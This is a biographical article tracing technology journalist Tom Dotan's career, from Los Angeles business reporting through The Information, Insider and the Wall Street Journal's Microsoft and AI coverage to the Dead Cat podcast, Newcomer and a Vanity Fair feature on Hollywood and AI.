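# Tom Dotan: A Technology Journalist's Career

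## From Los Angeles business news to The Information and Insider, 2012 to 2022

Tom Dotan is an American technology journalist who covers the business of artificial intelligence as a senior correspondent at Newcomer, Eric Newcomer's newsletter and events company on start-ups and venture capital. Before that he covered Microsoft and OpenAI for the Wall Street Journal. In the decade before he joined the Journal, he worked for a Los Angeles business newspaper and then for two online outlets, The Information and Insider, writing most often about online video and advertising.

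### Political freelancing and the Los Angeles Business Journal

Before covering technology, Dotan was a freelance political reporter, according to the biography The Information published when he joined its staff in 2014. He wrote for the Guardian, the Sacramento Bee, the American public radio business programme Marketplace and the Los Angeles public television station KCET. The only episode the biography recounts from those years is a self-deprecating joke that Herman Cain, a candidate in the 2012 Republican presidential primaries, once offered to fight him during the campaign and he declined.

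He also earned a master's degree in online journalism from the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. The biography doesn't give the year, but places the degree within the five years he had lived in Los Angeles by then, so between about 2009 and 2014.

From about 2012 he covered technology for the Los Angeles Business Journal, a local business weekly. He began reporting there on the subject he kept longest, the meeting of the technology industry and Hollywood. His next employer's biography of him says he broke stories on the struggles of online video and on tensions between technology companies and the film industry, especially the talent agencies that negotiate work for actors, writers and directors. The biography gives no headlines or dates for these stories. He also covered the rise and fall of subscription e-commerce, in which customers pay a regular fee for scheduled deliveries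 of goods.

The dates of Dotan's job at the Business Journal are easy to get wrong. When Insider hired him years later, Talking Biz News, a site that reports journalists' job moves, copied the 2014 biography almost word for word, including the phrase about having spent "the last two years" at the Business Journal. Those were the two years before 2014, and he worked at The Information before joining Insider.

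### The Information

Jessica Lessin, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, founded The Information in San Francisco in December 2013, so Dotan arrived within its first year or so. The subscription news site covers the technology industry and markets itself to the industry's executives. Other outlets often summarise its scoops for non-subscribers, and some of Dotan's stories are easiest to date from those summaries.

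His earliest articles at The Information continued with subjects similar to those he had covered in Los Angeles. In 2014 he was the sole author of articles about Netflix's deal with the comedian Chelsea Handler, Verizon's plans for internet video, and the online audience for that summer's football World Cup, which nobody could reliably count. He also wrote about "flash sale" retailers, which sell goods at a discount for a short time, a subject close to the e-commerce he had covered before. With a fifth article, on Facebook's efforts to sell advertising outside its own site, he began a line of reporting that took up much of his autumn.

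#### Facebook against Google in advertising

In late August 2014 Dotan and Amir Efrati reported in an exclusive for The Information that Facebook planned to challenge Google's DoubleClick that autumn. Google dominated display advertising, the banners and boxes on web pages, and much of its strength came from DoubleClick, a set of tools that advertisers used to buy space and publishers used to sell it. Digital Strategy Consulting's *Facebook planning DoubleClick rival* (2014) relayed the report on 27 August. Facebook was putting more resources into Atlas, an ad server (software that delivers ads and records how they perform) that it had bought from Microsoft in 2013 for an estimated $30 million to $50 million.

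MarTech's *Atlas Part Of Facebook Attack On Google Display Dominance* summarised the article as saying that Facebook planned to combine Atlas with LiveRail, a video advertising network it had recently acquired, and with its own mobile advertising business. This would give advertisers and their agencies a complete alternative to Google's tools.

The forecast of an autumn launch proved correct. Facebook introduced the rebuilt Atlas on 29 September 2014, as Kell (2014) reported in *Facebook's new ad platform will help marketers track you*. Within about a week, Dotan and Eric Newcomer published a less flattering follow-up in The Information, *Wary of Facebook, Publishers Wait on Atlas*. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, had presented Atlas on stage without the large publishers the company wanted. Citing three people close to the discussions, the two reporters wrote that Facebook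 executives had been talking to Twitter, Yahoo, Pinterest and others for weeks or months beforehand. The executives hoped these companies would let advertisers use Atlas to track how ads performed on their sites, which would help make it a new standard of measurement. In some cases, they had also wanted a publisher to join the announcement.

Dotan and Eric Newcomer also wrote that year about a court ruling on contractors as a warning for on-demand services, companies that send a driver or courier when a customer requests one through an app. The piece was an exception among Dotan's video and advertising stories, but he covered the same companies again for part of 2021. In *Listen to Newcomer*, Newcomer describes himself as an independent journalist who earlier covered start-ups for Bloomberg and The Information. He now heads the company where Dotan works.

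#### Netflix, Disney and YouTube

Two articles on Netflix show the media side of Dotan's coverage. The first, *How Media Companies Let Netflix in the Henhouse*, is an analysis that carries only Dotan's byline. It is the fourth part of a series called "Over the Top", the trade's term for video delivered over the internet instead of by cable or satellite.

Dotan argued in The Information that the entertainment companies had helped build their own competitor. Netflix offered to license their old films and television shows, which looked to the companies like extra cash for material they already owned. But the licensed shows made Netflix's streaming service worth having, and streaming drew viewers away from the companies' own television networks. Dotan pointed to weaker ratings and advertising income in the months before he wrote. He concluded only that it "appears likely" the companies gave up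 long-term prosperity for short-term money.

The other article is a scoop about Netflix's own spending. In early June 2019 Netflix's content chief, Ted Sarandos, told a meeting of several dozen film and television executives to be more careful with money. Jessica Toonkel, Dotan and Beejoli Shah reported the meeting in The Information, citing people familiar with it. Former employees also told them how Netflix judged whether a show had earned its budget. The company compared the show's cost with a measure of its viewing that gave more weight to new subscribers and to those Netflix thought likely to cancel. A show that attracted or kept subscribers could therefore justify a higher cost than the size of its audience alone would suggest.

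Executives had sometimes exempted expensive projects from this test if they expected them to create buzz and raise Netflix's standing in Hollywood. Sarandos now wanted these projects to attract large audiences as well. The news site Axios' *Netflix tightens its purse strings* (2019) summarised the story around 2 July and included a milder interpretation from Matthew Ball, a former head of strategy at Amazon Studios. Ball thought the new caution showed that Netflix was maturing, not that it was in trouble. The reporting is compatible with either view because it establishes what Sarandos asked for but not why.

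Dotan wrote about YouTube repeatedly. In 2014 he published a question-and-answer piece called *How Frat Jokes Led to YouTube—and then to Hollywood*. He later wrote an analysis with Nick Wingfield comparing YouTube and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power, with their rivals. The analysis probably dates from early 2020, because it appears next to the news of Hulu's absorption into Disney's streaming division in his list of articles at The Information.

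By 2020 he was also writing many short news items. His profile at The Information that summer listed briefs on the $3.5 billion that the coronavirus cost Disney's parks and resorts business, a Disney Plus executive's departure for the magazine publisher Condé Nast, and Pinterest's growing number of users. Another was about Microsoft, which he would later cover full time, and its talks to buy TikTok while the Trump administration prepared to order the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell. The profile doesn't name an author for these briefs, but they are very likely his, because another version of it has "By Tom Dotan" on similar items, including ones on Discord's revenue of $130 million for the previous year and a further move by Google away from tracking users for advertising.

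By 2017, Dotan was well enough known on the San Francisco technology beat to speak about it in public. That March, he sat on a panel about fake news with Katie Benner of the New York Times, Alex Kantrowitz of BuzzFeed, Matt Rosoff of CNBC and Jon Swartz of USA Today, Axios (2017) reported.

#### The Information's 411

For at least five years, Dotan's byline also appeared on The Information's 411, a weekly podcast in which the site's reporters discussed their stories. The Information describes it as offering "interviews, analysis, and wrap-ups" on the technology and media industries. An episode under his name came out on 26 February 2016, after his colleague Stephen Nellis visited Amazon's first retail store in Seattle. Others followed until early 2021.

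Most episodes started from a reporter's recent article. In December 2016, Efrati went over a Google story on an episode at The Information, and Lessin discussed the lack of diversity in the technology industry. In May 2020, a colleague reviewed the first-quarter results of Snap, Twitter and Facebook for The Information's listeners to see how they had fared as the pandemic began. In one episode, Dotan and a colleague discussed how Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had pushed through a disastrous redesign of its app.

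The programme occasionally covered subjects other than the week's news. In a December 2018 episode, Lessin explained how business models for news had changed since she started The Information. A September 2020 episode consisted of highlights from conference interviews with Laurene Powell Jobs, president of the Emerson Collective, and Jenna Lyons.

Dotan spoke on the programme as well as posting it. He and Lessin reviewed 2019 in the episode that The Information published on 3 January 2020, but the following week's episode, on the losses of Uber's shared-ride service, has Priya Anand's byline. Dotan returned to podcasting with Dead Cat, which was made outside The Information.

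### Insider

Dotan moved to Insider, as Business Insider was then called, in about March 2021. It was a much broader publication than The Information, covering business, technology and general news for a mass readership, and it reserved some of its reporting for subscribers.

The month of Dotan's move to Insider is an inference. One of his last items at The Information was a brief on BuzzFeed's layoffs at HuffPost, which took place in early March 2021. Talking Biz News announced his hiring at about the time it reported that Berber Jin, a Business Insider reporter, was leaving for The Information and would start there on 15 March. Insider was recruiting in related fields that spring; Roush (2021), in *Insider hires dotLA's Bergman for VC/startups coverage*, described its venture capital and start-ups desk as growing.

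Dotan's first beat at Insider was the gig economy, in which people take work job by job through an app, usually as contractors rather than employees. He was to cover Uber, the grocery delivery company Instacart and the restaurant delivery company DoorDash, along with the wider effect of technology on work. Insider had advertised for a gig-companies reporter, very probably for the post Dotan filled. The advertisement, which Talking Biz News reprinted, called for someone who would "source up" inside the companies, meaning find employees willing to talk, and break news about the people running them and how their decisions affected labour and the economy. It also described an industry under strain, in which Uber had shed side businesses and laid off thousands of workers during the pandemic, and Airbnb had taken on billions of dollars in debt.

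It is unclear whether Dotan wrote Insider's best-known Uber scoop from those months. In September 2021, Insider reported that Sukumar Rathnam, Uber's chief technology officer, was leaving after about a year and had been increasingly at odds with the chief product officer, Sundeep Jain. An Uber spokesperson confirmed the departure on 14 September without giving a reason. Bloomberg's *Uber Tech Chief Steps Down After Less Than a Year* credited Business Insider with reporting the news first, and Euronews (2021) credited it with the account of the quarrel, but neither named the reporter. The story was on Dotan's beat and was the kind of inside account the advertisement asked for, but this makes him only a plausible author.

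The same uncertainty applies to the rest of Insider's gig-economy coverage that year. Bloomberg Second Measure, a company that analyses consumer spending, lists several Insider articles without their authors. One, from 20 September, is about how Uber's employees worried when its market value fell below DoorDash's for the first time. Another, from 6 October, is about an Uber deal with McDonald's that helped DoorDash become the dominant delivery company. The articles are about companies Dotan covered, but Insider had other reporters, so they cannot be attributed to him without a byline.

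He later became a senior tech correspondent covering YouTube, Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Roush (2023), in *WSJ hires Dotan to cover Microsoft and business tech*, gives that as his job when the Journal recruited him in January 2023, but doesn't say when he changed beats or mention any Google stories he wrote at Insider. The assignment returned him to companies he knew, since he had been writing about YouTube and Google's advertising business since 2014.

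## Covering Microsoft and the business of AI at the Wall Street Journal

The Wall Street Journal hired Dotan from Insider, where he had written about Google, to cover Microsoft and business technology, as Roush reported on 6 January 2023. He stayed for a little over two years. Most of his best-documented stories from that time are about what Microsoft spent on AI, what it charged for it, and whether customers thought the price was fair.

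### How a Microsoft beat became an AI beat

The Journal's advertisement for the post, which Talking Biz News reprinted, stressed cloud computing, video games and acquisitions. It said Microsoft was on a "years-long acquisition spree". It also called cloud computing, the rental of computing power, one of the technology giants' most intense areas of competition, with tens of billions of dollars a year going into it.

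OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about five weeks before Roush announced Dotan's hiring. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and had invested more than $13 billion in it by mid-2024, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. OpenAI ran its services on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and supplied the technology behind AI features in many Microsoft products. A reporter covering Microsoft therefore had to follow OpenAI too, and much of the news about cloud computing now involved AI.

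Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its Bing search engine, its Office programs, and GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. It named several of the resulting assistants Copilot, which makes them easy to confuse. Dotan covered both GitHub Copilot, which writes code, and Copilot for Microsoft 365, which works inside Office programs such as Word and Outlook. The two have separate prices and customers.

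### Bing's share of search

Microsoft introduced the AI-powered Bing on 7 February 2023 at an event attended by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune (2023) reported that when asked for an egg substitute, the new Bing listed several, with the amount of each that equals one egg. At first, people could only try a limited number of queries or join a waiting list. Microsoft said that taking even one percentage point of the search market from Google could add $2 billion in revenue.

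On 17 August Dotan reported that Bing's share had barely moved. The Benton Institute's *Even AI Hasn’t Helped Microsoft’s Bing Chip Away at Google’s Search Dominance* summarises his evidence. StatCounter gave Bing 3% of the worldwide market in July, the same as in January, the month before the launch. Similarweb found that Bing had about 1% of Google's monthly visitors in July, also much the same as in January. Dotan partly blamed Microsoft's handling of the launch. He also quoted Daniel Tunkelang, a search consultant who had worked with Google, as calling the new Bing "cute, but not a game changer".

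Microsoft called the new Bing a success and disputed the data, arguing that outside firms weren't counting everyone who went directly to Bing's chat page. This objection has some merit for StatCounter, which calculates market share from the visits that search engines send to other websites, because someone who gets an answer in a chat may never click through to another site. The objection seems weaker for Similarweb, which estimates visits to Bing itself.

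Less than two months later, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella came close to agreeing with the story. He admitted while testifying in the antitrust case against Google that even ChatGPT hadn't helped Microsoft's market share, according to an October 2023 headline on Fortune's *BING* topic page.

Bing's market share has since grown. MediaPost's *Microsoft Bing Market Share Grows As Google's Slightly Declines* reports that Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, put the gain since early 2023 at about 2.1% by Comscore's count and 3.4% by StatCounter's, and credited AI. Ribas had an obvious interest in the result, but the figures come from outside firms, one of which Dotan had also used. If they are percentage points, Bing has gained more than the one point that looked difficult in 2023.

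### What the Copilots cost, and what customers would pay

In October 2023 the Journal reported, in another story from Dotan's beat, that GitHub Copilot was losing Microsoft an average of more than $20 a month per user. Gizmodo's *So Far, AI Is a Money Pit That Isn’t Paying Off* used this as its first example when summarizing the Journal's wider finding that technology companies were struggling to profit from AI.

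Individual users paid $10 a month, so the average user was costing Microsoft more than $30. Some cost as much as $80. Ordinary software costs its maker almost nothing extra when a customer uses it more, but GitHub Copilot sends requests to a language model in a data centre, and each request uses computing power that Microsoft has to pay for. Heavier use therefore raises Microsoft's costs, while the flat monthly fee brings in no extra revenue.

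The loss figure came from an unnamed source and covered only the first few months of 2023. By the summer of 2024, Nadella was telling investors that GitHub Copilot had accounted for over 40% of GitHub's revenue growth that year and was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Fortune (2024) worked out from this that Copilot's revenue was a little over $200 million a year and very likely below $400 million. These revenue figures show that programmers were buying the product, but not whether Microsoft had stopped losing money on each user.

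Competitors later overtook it. In *Microsoft Executives Sound the Alarm Over GitHub's Eroding AI Lead*, Holmes reported for The Information that GitHub had struggled to respond to newer coding tools and had annoyed large customers with frequent outages.

The cost of running AI also remained a problem, and by 2026 it was affecting Microsoft as a customer. The company had reportedly begun cancelling most of its direct licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only six months after giving its developers access. Angelo (2026) wrote in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI’s real cost problem* that Microsoft was moving its engineers to a version of GitHub Copilot.

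Dotan's next Copilot story looked at the price from the buyer's side. In July 2023, Microsoft announced that Copilot for Microsoft 365 would cost $30 per user per month, on top of what most business customers already paid for Office (Bass, 2023, *Microsoft will charge you $30 per month to use A.I. tools*). At that price, a company with 1,000 employees would pay an extra $360,000 a year to give them all Copilot.

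The Journal's story on the early testers of Microsoft's AI assistant appeared on 13 February 2024. Employees had been eager to try the assistant, and testers found it useful. It could summarise emails, write text and create documents, but it occasionally made mistakes. Some testers doubted that it was worth the cost, and some said they wouldn't spend $30 a month on it for every employee, according to PYMNTS's *Business Users Give Microsoft’s AI Assistant Mixed Reviews*. Microsoft replied that early demand was unprecedented, but didn't say how many customers had signed up.

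The two accounts are compatible. Many companies could each have bought the assistant for a few employees, which Microsoft would see as strong demand and a reporter calling its customers would see as caution. Without sales figures, nobody outside Microsoft could tell how far such trials would spread. Two years later, Fortune's *Microsoft lost its way in the AI race* (2026) judged that the early alliance with OpenAI hadn't been enough to keep Microsoft in first place, and asked whether Copilot could get it back on course.

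### The Inflection deal

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection, and almost all of Inflection's employees. It also agreed to pay the start-up around $650 million in licensing fees to resell its technology. Inflection, which had made a chatbot called Pi, remained a separate company, at least on paper, with new managers and a new business selling services to companies.

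Early that June, Dotan reported in the Journal that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the deal. US law requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them, so that regulators can examine the effect on competition. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft had avoided that review by arranging to gain control of Inflection without formally buying it.

The report drew on a person familiar with the matter and records the Journal had seen. The FTC had sent civil subpoenas to both companies, asking for documents going back about two years. If it decided that Microsoft should have reported the deal, it could ask a court to fine the company and suspend the transaction during a full investigation. In *Microsoft?*, a commentary on the Journal's story, Siegler found the inquiry unsurprising and thought the strangest thing about the deal was how brazen it looked.

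Both companies denied that this was a disguised takeover. Ted Shelton, Inflection's new chief operating officer, told the Journal that he wasn't aware of an investigation. He described Inflection as "a wholly independent company" in which Microsoft had no investment. Microsoft told GeekWire that the agreements had let it recruit people to speed up work on Copilot while Inflection continued its own business. It said it took its duty to report transactions seriously and was confident that it had complied.

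Shelton's point about investment doesn't quite address the FTC's suspicion that Microsoft had acquired what mattered at Inflection, its people and the right to its technology, without owning any of the company.

The story appeared at almost the same time as a New York Times report that the FTC would lead a broader antitrust investigation of Microsoft and OpenAI. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same hirings and cleared them on 4 September 2024, according to its case page, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). *Trump’s FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* (Nylen, Sisco and Bass, 2025) reported that the FTC, under a new administration, was still pursuing a wide-ranging antitrust investigation of Microsoft in March 2025.

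### Amazon's cloud chief

Dotan also covered Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. In June 2024 he profiled Matt Garman, who had replaced Adam Selipsky as head of Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, on 3 June. When Amazon announced the change, it praised Selipsky for helping customers spend more efficiently, even when that reduced short-term revenue, and for releasing AI services such as Bedrock and Amazon Q. Too little is on record about the profile to compare its findings with those of the Microsoft stories.

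### Altman and Nadella

Dotan was reporting on strains between Microsoft and OpenAI within six months of joining the Journal. On 15 June 2023 he joined host Zoe Thomas on the Journal podcast episode *The Awkward Partnership Between Microsoft and OpenAI* (2023) to explain how the companies' unconventional partnership could cause conflicts. The episode came out in the same week that the Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported conflict and confusion between the two companies.

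Microsoft disputed that report almost at once. *Microsoft defies media report of issues in tie with OpenAI* (Seo, 2023) reports that Eric Boyd, the vice president in charge of Microsoft's AI platform, told the Korea Economic Daily on 16 June that the two companies would keep working closely together. Both accounts could be accurate, since partners can disagree and still have good reasons to stay together.

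Microsoft was meanwhile preparing to depend less on OpenAI. After leaving Inflection, Suleyman ran a new division called Microsoft AI, where his team was developing its own model. A Journal article about Nadella's strategy, excerpted by OODA Loop, cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that some future Microsoft products could switch from OpenAI's technology to that model. The article presented this as typical of Nadella, who had repeatedly picked new partners and upended his own strategies in a decade as chief executive.

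By January 2025 OpenAI was also looking beyond Microsoft. That month it and other companies announced Stargate, a venture to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Its backers, which did not include Microsoft, pledged up to $500 billion. On 28 January Dotan appeared on The Journal, the paper's news podcast, in a 22-minute episode about how the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft had deteriorated. The episode's title, The Wall Street Journal's *The Unraveling of OpenAI and Microsoft's Bromance* (2025), was much blunter than the phrase "awkward partnership" used in 2023.

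The Journal published its best-known article on the two chief executives, "Altman and Nadella, Who Ignited the Modern AI Boom Together, Are Drifting Apart", in April 2025, after Dotan had left. Deepa Seetharaman, Berber Jin and Keach Hagey reported that the two men were increasingly at odds, including over the computing power that Microsoft provided to OpenAI. Siegler, in *Hey Jealousy*, saw little new in the article, which suggests that the Journal and others had already reported much of the story.

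In October 2025, OpenAI finished restructuring its for-profit arm with Microsoft's agreement. Microsoft kept most of what it had valued in the partnership and received a large equity stake (Nolan, 2025), so "unraveling" turned out to be too strong a word, at least for the business side.

### Colleagues and shared bylines

Dotan's subjects at the Journal are easier to establish than his co-authors. The Benton Institute, an American non-profit that summarises communications news, lists the Bing and Inflection stories on its author page, *Tom Dotan*, without naming a co-author for either. A summary can easily leave one out, so this doesn't prove that he wrote them alone. Other outlets that picked up his stories tended to credit the paper rather than its reporters.

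Seetharaman, Jin and Hagey covered the same companies as Dotan, so they likely collaborated with him, but he isn't named in the byline of the article the three share.

Ben Fritz, the Journal's artificial intelligence editor, oversaw its coverage of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and Jason Dean ran all technology coverage from San Francisco. Another editor, Eric Bellman, had handled stories on business technology and AI. All three lost their jobs on the same day as Dotan.

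### The job cuts of March 2025

The Journal eliminated Dotan's job on Tuesday 4 March 2025. In *Here are the WSJ tech journalists whose jobs were eliminated*, Roush (2025) listed six reporters and five editors, and described Dotan's beat as Microsoft, Salesforce and other business technology companies. The list also included the reporters who covered Apple, Google and the semiconductor makers. Aaron Tilley, the Apple reporter, had previously covered Microsoft.

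The editor-in-chief, Emma Tucker, told the staff that the cuts were part of a change in how the paper would cover technology. She was merging the technology reporters into a larger technology and media group based in New York and giving more of them broad subjects. "Fewer will focus narrowly on individual companies," she wrote in a memo published in full in *WSJ cuts tech staff, creates tech and media team* (Roush, 2025). Dotan's post was the kind she wanted fewer of. Tucker did not discuss the quality of anyone's reporting, and she thanked those leaving for their contributions.

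The journalists' union, IAPE 1096, objected. Earlier that day, it had filed a grievance over the paper's decision to split some of the San Francisco technology reporters into different departments, which it said might have weakened their seniority protection. In a statement published in *WSJ lays off reporters in San Francisco, New York* (Roush, 2025), the union also complained of a restructuring that "seems to have no end".

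By 9 May, Oliver Darcy of the media newsletter Status was reporting that the Journal had completely reversed the new plan, according to *WSJ does a 180 on the tech team shakeup* (Roush, 2025). Dotan didn't get his old beat back, and by autumn Sebastian Herrera was covering Microsoft for the paper. On 28 October Herrera (2025) posted the Journal's story on the OpenAI restructuring, which put Microsoft's new stake in the company at 27%.

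## The Dead Cat podcast, Newcomer and magazine writing

After the Journal cut his job, Dotan went to work for Eric Newcomer. According to Newcomer, he, Dotan and Katie Benner became friends in San Francisco in 2014, when all three were technology reporters at The Information. In 2021 they started a podcast, Dead Cat. Dotan returned in April 2025 as a guest on the show that had replaced it, and five days later he published his first article in Newcomer's newsletter.

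### Dead Cat

The first episode came out on 23 August 2021. By then the three had different employers. Dotan was covering the gig economy for Insider, which let him co-host the show, and Benner was at the New York Times. Eric Newcomer had left Bloomberg the year before to start his newsletter. Dotan and Newcomer hosted, and Benner joined them as a guest every few episodes. They had been gossiping for years in a Signal group chat, and in *Tech Workers of the World Unite. Or Don't*, Newcomer described the show as that chat in podcast form.

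The name Dead Cat comes from text messages that a shareholder lawsuit made public. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was coaching Mark Zuckerberg on how to persuade Facebook's board to let him keep control of the company even if he sold shares. Andreessen texted that the cat was in the bag and the bag was in the river, and Zuckerberg asked whether that meant the cat was dead.

Dead Cat appeared on most Tuesdays. Some episodes were interviews and others were conversations among the hosts, with early ones running from about half an hour to an hour, according to My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of Newcomer Podcast*. The hosts discussed the week's technology news and how reporters had covered it. Their first guest, Parker Conrad, the chief executive of the software company Rippling, complained that the technology press listened too much to venture capitalists. The third, Liz Jarvis-Shean,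 ran communications and policy at DoorDash, which Dotan was covering for Insider. She and the hosts debated whether the media had become too critical of the industry.

Many later guests were reporters, including Deepa Seetharaman, who already worked at the Journal. The most popular episode featured Emil Michael, formerly the top deputy to Uber's ex-chief executive Travis Kalanick, and examined how the media had covered Kalanick's rise and fall.

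In an episode from about mid-November 2021 on union organising at technology companies, Dotan argued that unions hadn't caught on as much as the "cheerleading" press coverage might have led people to expect.

He also ran the show that autumn while his co-host, Eric Newcomer, was on holiday. He and Benner discussed employees who leak to reporters and the global spread of gig work. They then interviewed Ben Smith, at the time the New York Times media columnist, about his reporting on deception at the digital media company Ozy. They recorded the interview a few hours before Ozy announced that it was shutting down. Dotan had covered digital media companies himself, and he drew on that experience again in December in Newcomer's *Dipping into Miami* (2021), in which the hosts discussed BuzzFeed's stock market listing.

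Near the end of the show's run, just before Thanksgiving in 2022, the three interviewed Jason Calacanis, a technology reporter turned investor who had backed Uber early. He was by then a host of All-In, a far larger podcast that many in Silicon Valley preferred to the press. Newcomer's *Going All-In on the Tech/Media War (w/Jason Calacanis)* introduces the episode. They wanted to know why All-In had succeeded and where the industry's quarrel with the media was heading. They also tried to get him to discuss Elon Musk's Twitter, though he had warned them that he wouldn't.

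In December 2022, Eric Newcomer announced that Dotan was leaving for the Journal and that Dead Cat was ending in its existing form after 69 episodes. He invited readers to send Dotan tips about Microsoft. The podcast had a small audience of journalists, public relations people and start-up employees, but Eric Newcomer noted that it apparently ranked second among technology news podcasts that week.

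He relaunched it as Newcomer in March 2023, on the same podcast feed, with himself as the only host. He planned to talk less about the media and more about business. He told listeners that Dotan was "off skewering Marc Benioff", the chief executive of Salesforce, for the Journal.

### From guest to senior correspondent

Dotan returned to the podcast on 11 April 2025, a little over five weeks after losing the Journal job. By then Eric Newcomer was presenting it with Madeline Renbarger, the first reporter he had hired. The episode covered the stock market's fall after President Trump announced new tariffs, and what the tariffs would do to the technology industry.

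On 16 April Dotan introduced himself to the newsletter's readers as a freelancer. He said in *Foundation Models Soar Even as the Economy Unravels* (2025) that he would write about AI, venture capital and the ways large technology companies shape the start-up industry. Nine days later the newsletter was calling him "our new senior correspondent". It isn't clear when the freelance arrangement became a staff job, or whether the new title marked the change. Newcomer's staff page still listed him as senior correspondent in late October 2026 and described his subject as the business of AI.

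The company is tiny compared with the Journal, with four full-time employees according to Eric Newcomer's biography. Dotan's colleagues include Jonathan Weber, the editor at large and a former global technology editor at Reuters. The newsletter had over 106,000 subscribers in September 2026, by Newcomer's count. It is aimed at investors and charges $225 a year for full access. It also earns money from sponsors and conferences.

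It also openly mixes news with opinion. Dotan writes his articles there in the first person, with phrases such as "I hear" and "people told me", and judges executives by name. The articles often sound more like Dead Cat than a news report in the Journal.

### Who pays for AI

Dotan's first article for Newcomer was about how much money AI companies were making. Two people familiar with the figures told him that Anthropic had taken in about $950 million in 2024. Two-thirds of it came from the company's API, which other companies pay to use so that their software can send requests to Anthropic's models. By the first quarter of 2025, annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) had reached $2 billion. Dotan reported that it could be as high as $4 billion by the end of the year. He also reported a projection of around $200 million for Perplexity, an AI search company.

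Dotan was cautious about the sources of Anthropic's revenue. Some of its keenest customers were unprofitable start-ups that made coding tools, such as Cursor. Such start-ups pay Anthropic partly with their investors' money, so the payments may stop if the investors stop funding them. Dotan called this arrangement practically a tradition in Silicon Valley, one that had "blown up from time to time".

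Four months later, in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost*, Dotan (2025) looked at the same payments from the customer's side. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, was growing fast but running up huge bills with Anthropic, and it was hurrying to fix pricing that lost it too much money. Dotan suggested that OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, might have come at the right time for Anysphere, presumably because a strong rival to Anthropic's models would give it more choice of supplier. Anysphere's chief executive, Michael Truell, praised GPT-5 as "incredibly smart" during OpenAI's launch broadcast. Dotan pointed out that OpenAI was an early investor in Anysphere and had once tried to buy it, so Truell wasn't a neutral judge.

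In December 2025, when OpenAI declared a "Code Red" over Google's progress, Dotan's colleagues cited his early work on the competition between AI companies. In *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Shows the Power of Perceptions in the AI Race*, Renbarger, Newcomer and Weber (2025) recalled that he had written in April that Google was never very far behind. His wording in the 16 April article was slightly different. He wrote that Google "may have finally shaken off its laggard status".

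### Microsoft again

Dotan's second article at Newcomer, *Microsoft's Big AI Hire Can't Match OpenAI* (Dotan and Renbarger, 2025), was about Microsoft, which he had covered for the Journal. Dotan and Renbarger share the byline of the 25 April newsletter, but a line above the main article credits it to Dotan, so Renbarger probably wrote other items in the issue.

The article opens with a slide that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had shown to the company's executives the month before. It charted weekly users of Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, which is a different product from the coding and Office assistants of the same name. The number had barely changed for a year, at around 20 million, while ChatGPT's had climbed towards 400 million. Slashdot, a technology news forum, reposted the article's opening the same day under the title *Microsoft's Big AI Hire Can't Match OpenAI*.

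Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired in the Inflection deal, had run Copilot for most of that time. Several training runs for his team's own model, MAI-1, gave disappointing results, and a quarrel followed.

For one training run, a Microsoft research group had mixed ordinary web text with synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a larger AI model. Karén Simonyan, who had co-founded Inflection with Suleyman, argued that the synthetic data had "contaminated" the process. The two teams then disagreed in an open Slack channel over whether such data produces useful models or only ones that score well on tests. The channel existed only because Microsoft had let the Inflection employees keep using Slack instead of its own Teams. Microsoft later moved the research group back to its research division, and the group's leader left for OpenAI.

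Dotan and Renbarger did not blame Suleyman for everything. Relations between Microsoft and OpenAI were bad for reasons on both sides, and Microsoft might not need a leading model of its own now that several companies sold good ones. Satya Nadella wanted a popular consumer product from Suleyman, and Copilot wasn't one. Dotan also mentions in the article that he and colleagues at the Journal, whom he doesn't name, had reported Sam Altman's dislike of Suleyman.

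The judgement on Copilot has held up fairly well. In March 2026 Microsoft gave the product to another executive, Jacob Andreou, and moved Suleyman to developing frontier models, the most advanced kind. Oddly, this was work that Dotan had thought Microsoft might be able to do without. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites an estimate of around six million daily users for Copilot in February 2026, against 440 million for ChatGPT. Daily and weekly figures aren't comparable, but the gap was clearly still enormous.

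Later that month Dotan reassessed Nadella. By the usual account, Nadella rescued Microsoft after Steve Ballmer's troubled years in charge, made a success of its cloud business, and moved into AI before his rivals by betting on OpenAI. "It's a legend I know well because I helped create it," Dotan (2026) wrote in *The Trials of Satya Nadella*. He may be too hard on himself, since several of his best-documented Journal stories, such as those on Bing and the Office Copilot, were sceptical about Microsoft's AI products.

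### Hollywood and AI in Vanity Fair

Dotan also writes freelance features. His Newcomer biography mentions "magazines like Vanity Fair" but names no others. His Vanity Fair feature, *The Elephant in the Room*, ran in the magazine's 2026 Hollywood issue, published in December 2025. It covers the uneasy relationship between the technology and film industries, returning to his first subject as a technology reporter.

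He begins with a dinner in October 2025 at the Los Angeles home of the director Timur Bekmambetov, where film executives met the heads of AI start-ups. Most of the guests stood to gain from AI in film, as Dotan acknowledges, so he also interviewed people who weren't selling it. They included the directors Darren Aronofsky and David Ayer, the writer and producer David Goyer, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, executive director of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. At least two dozen well-known film-makers and performers didn't answer his questions. One major producer who favoured AI refused to speak on the record for fear of the reaction.

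Dotan found that many studios were restricting directors' use of generative AI while quietly hoping that it would eventually save them a lot of money. Bekmambetov encountered these restrictions while making Mercy, an Amazon film about a murder trial with an AI judge. Amazon is a large investor in AI, but Bekmambetov said its executives told him to use none in the film's voices, images or visual effects. He thought they had a point, given the legal risks. Amazon didn't respond to the magazine.

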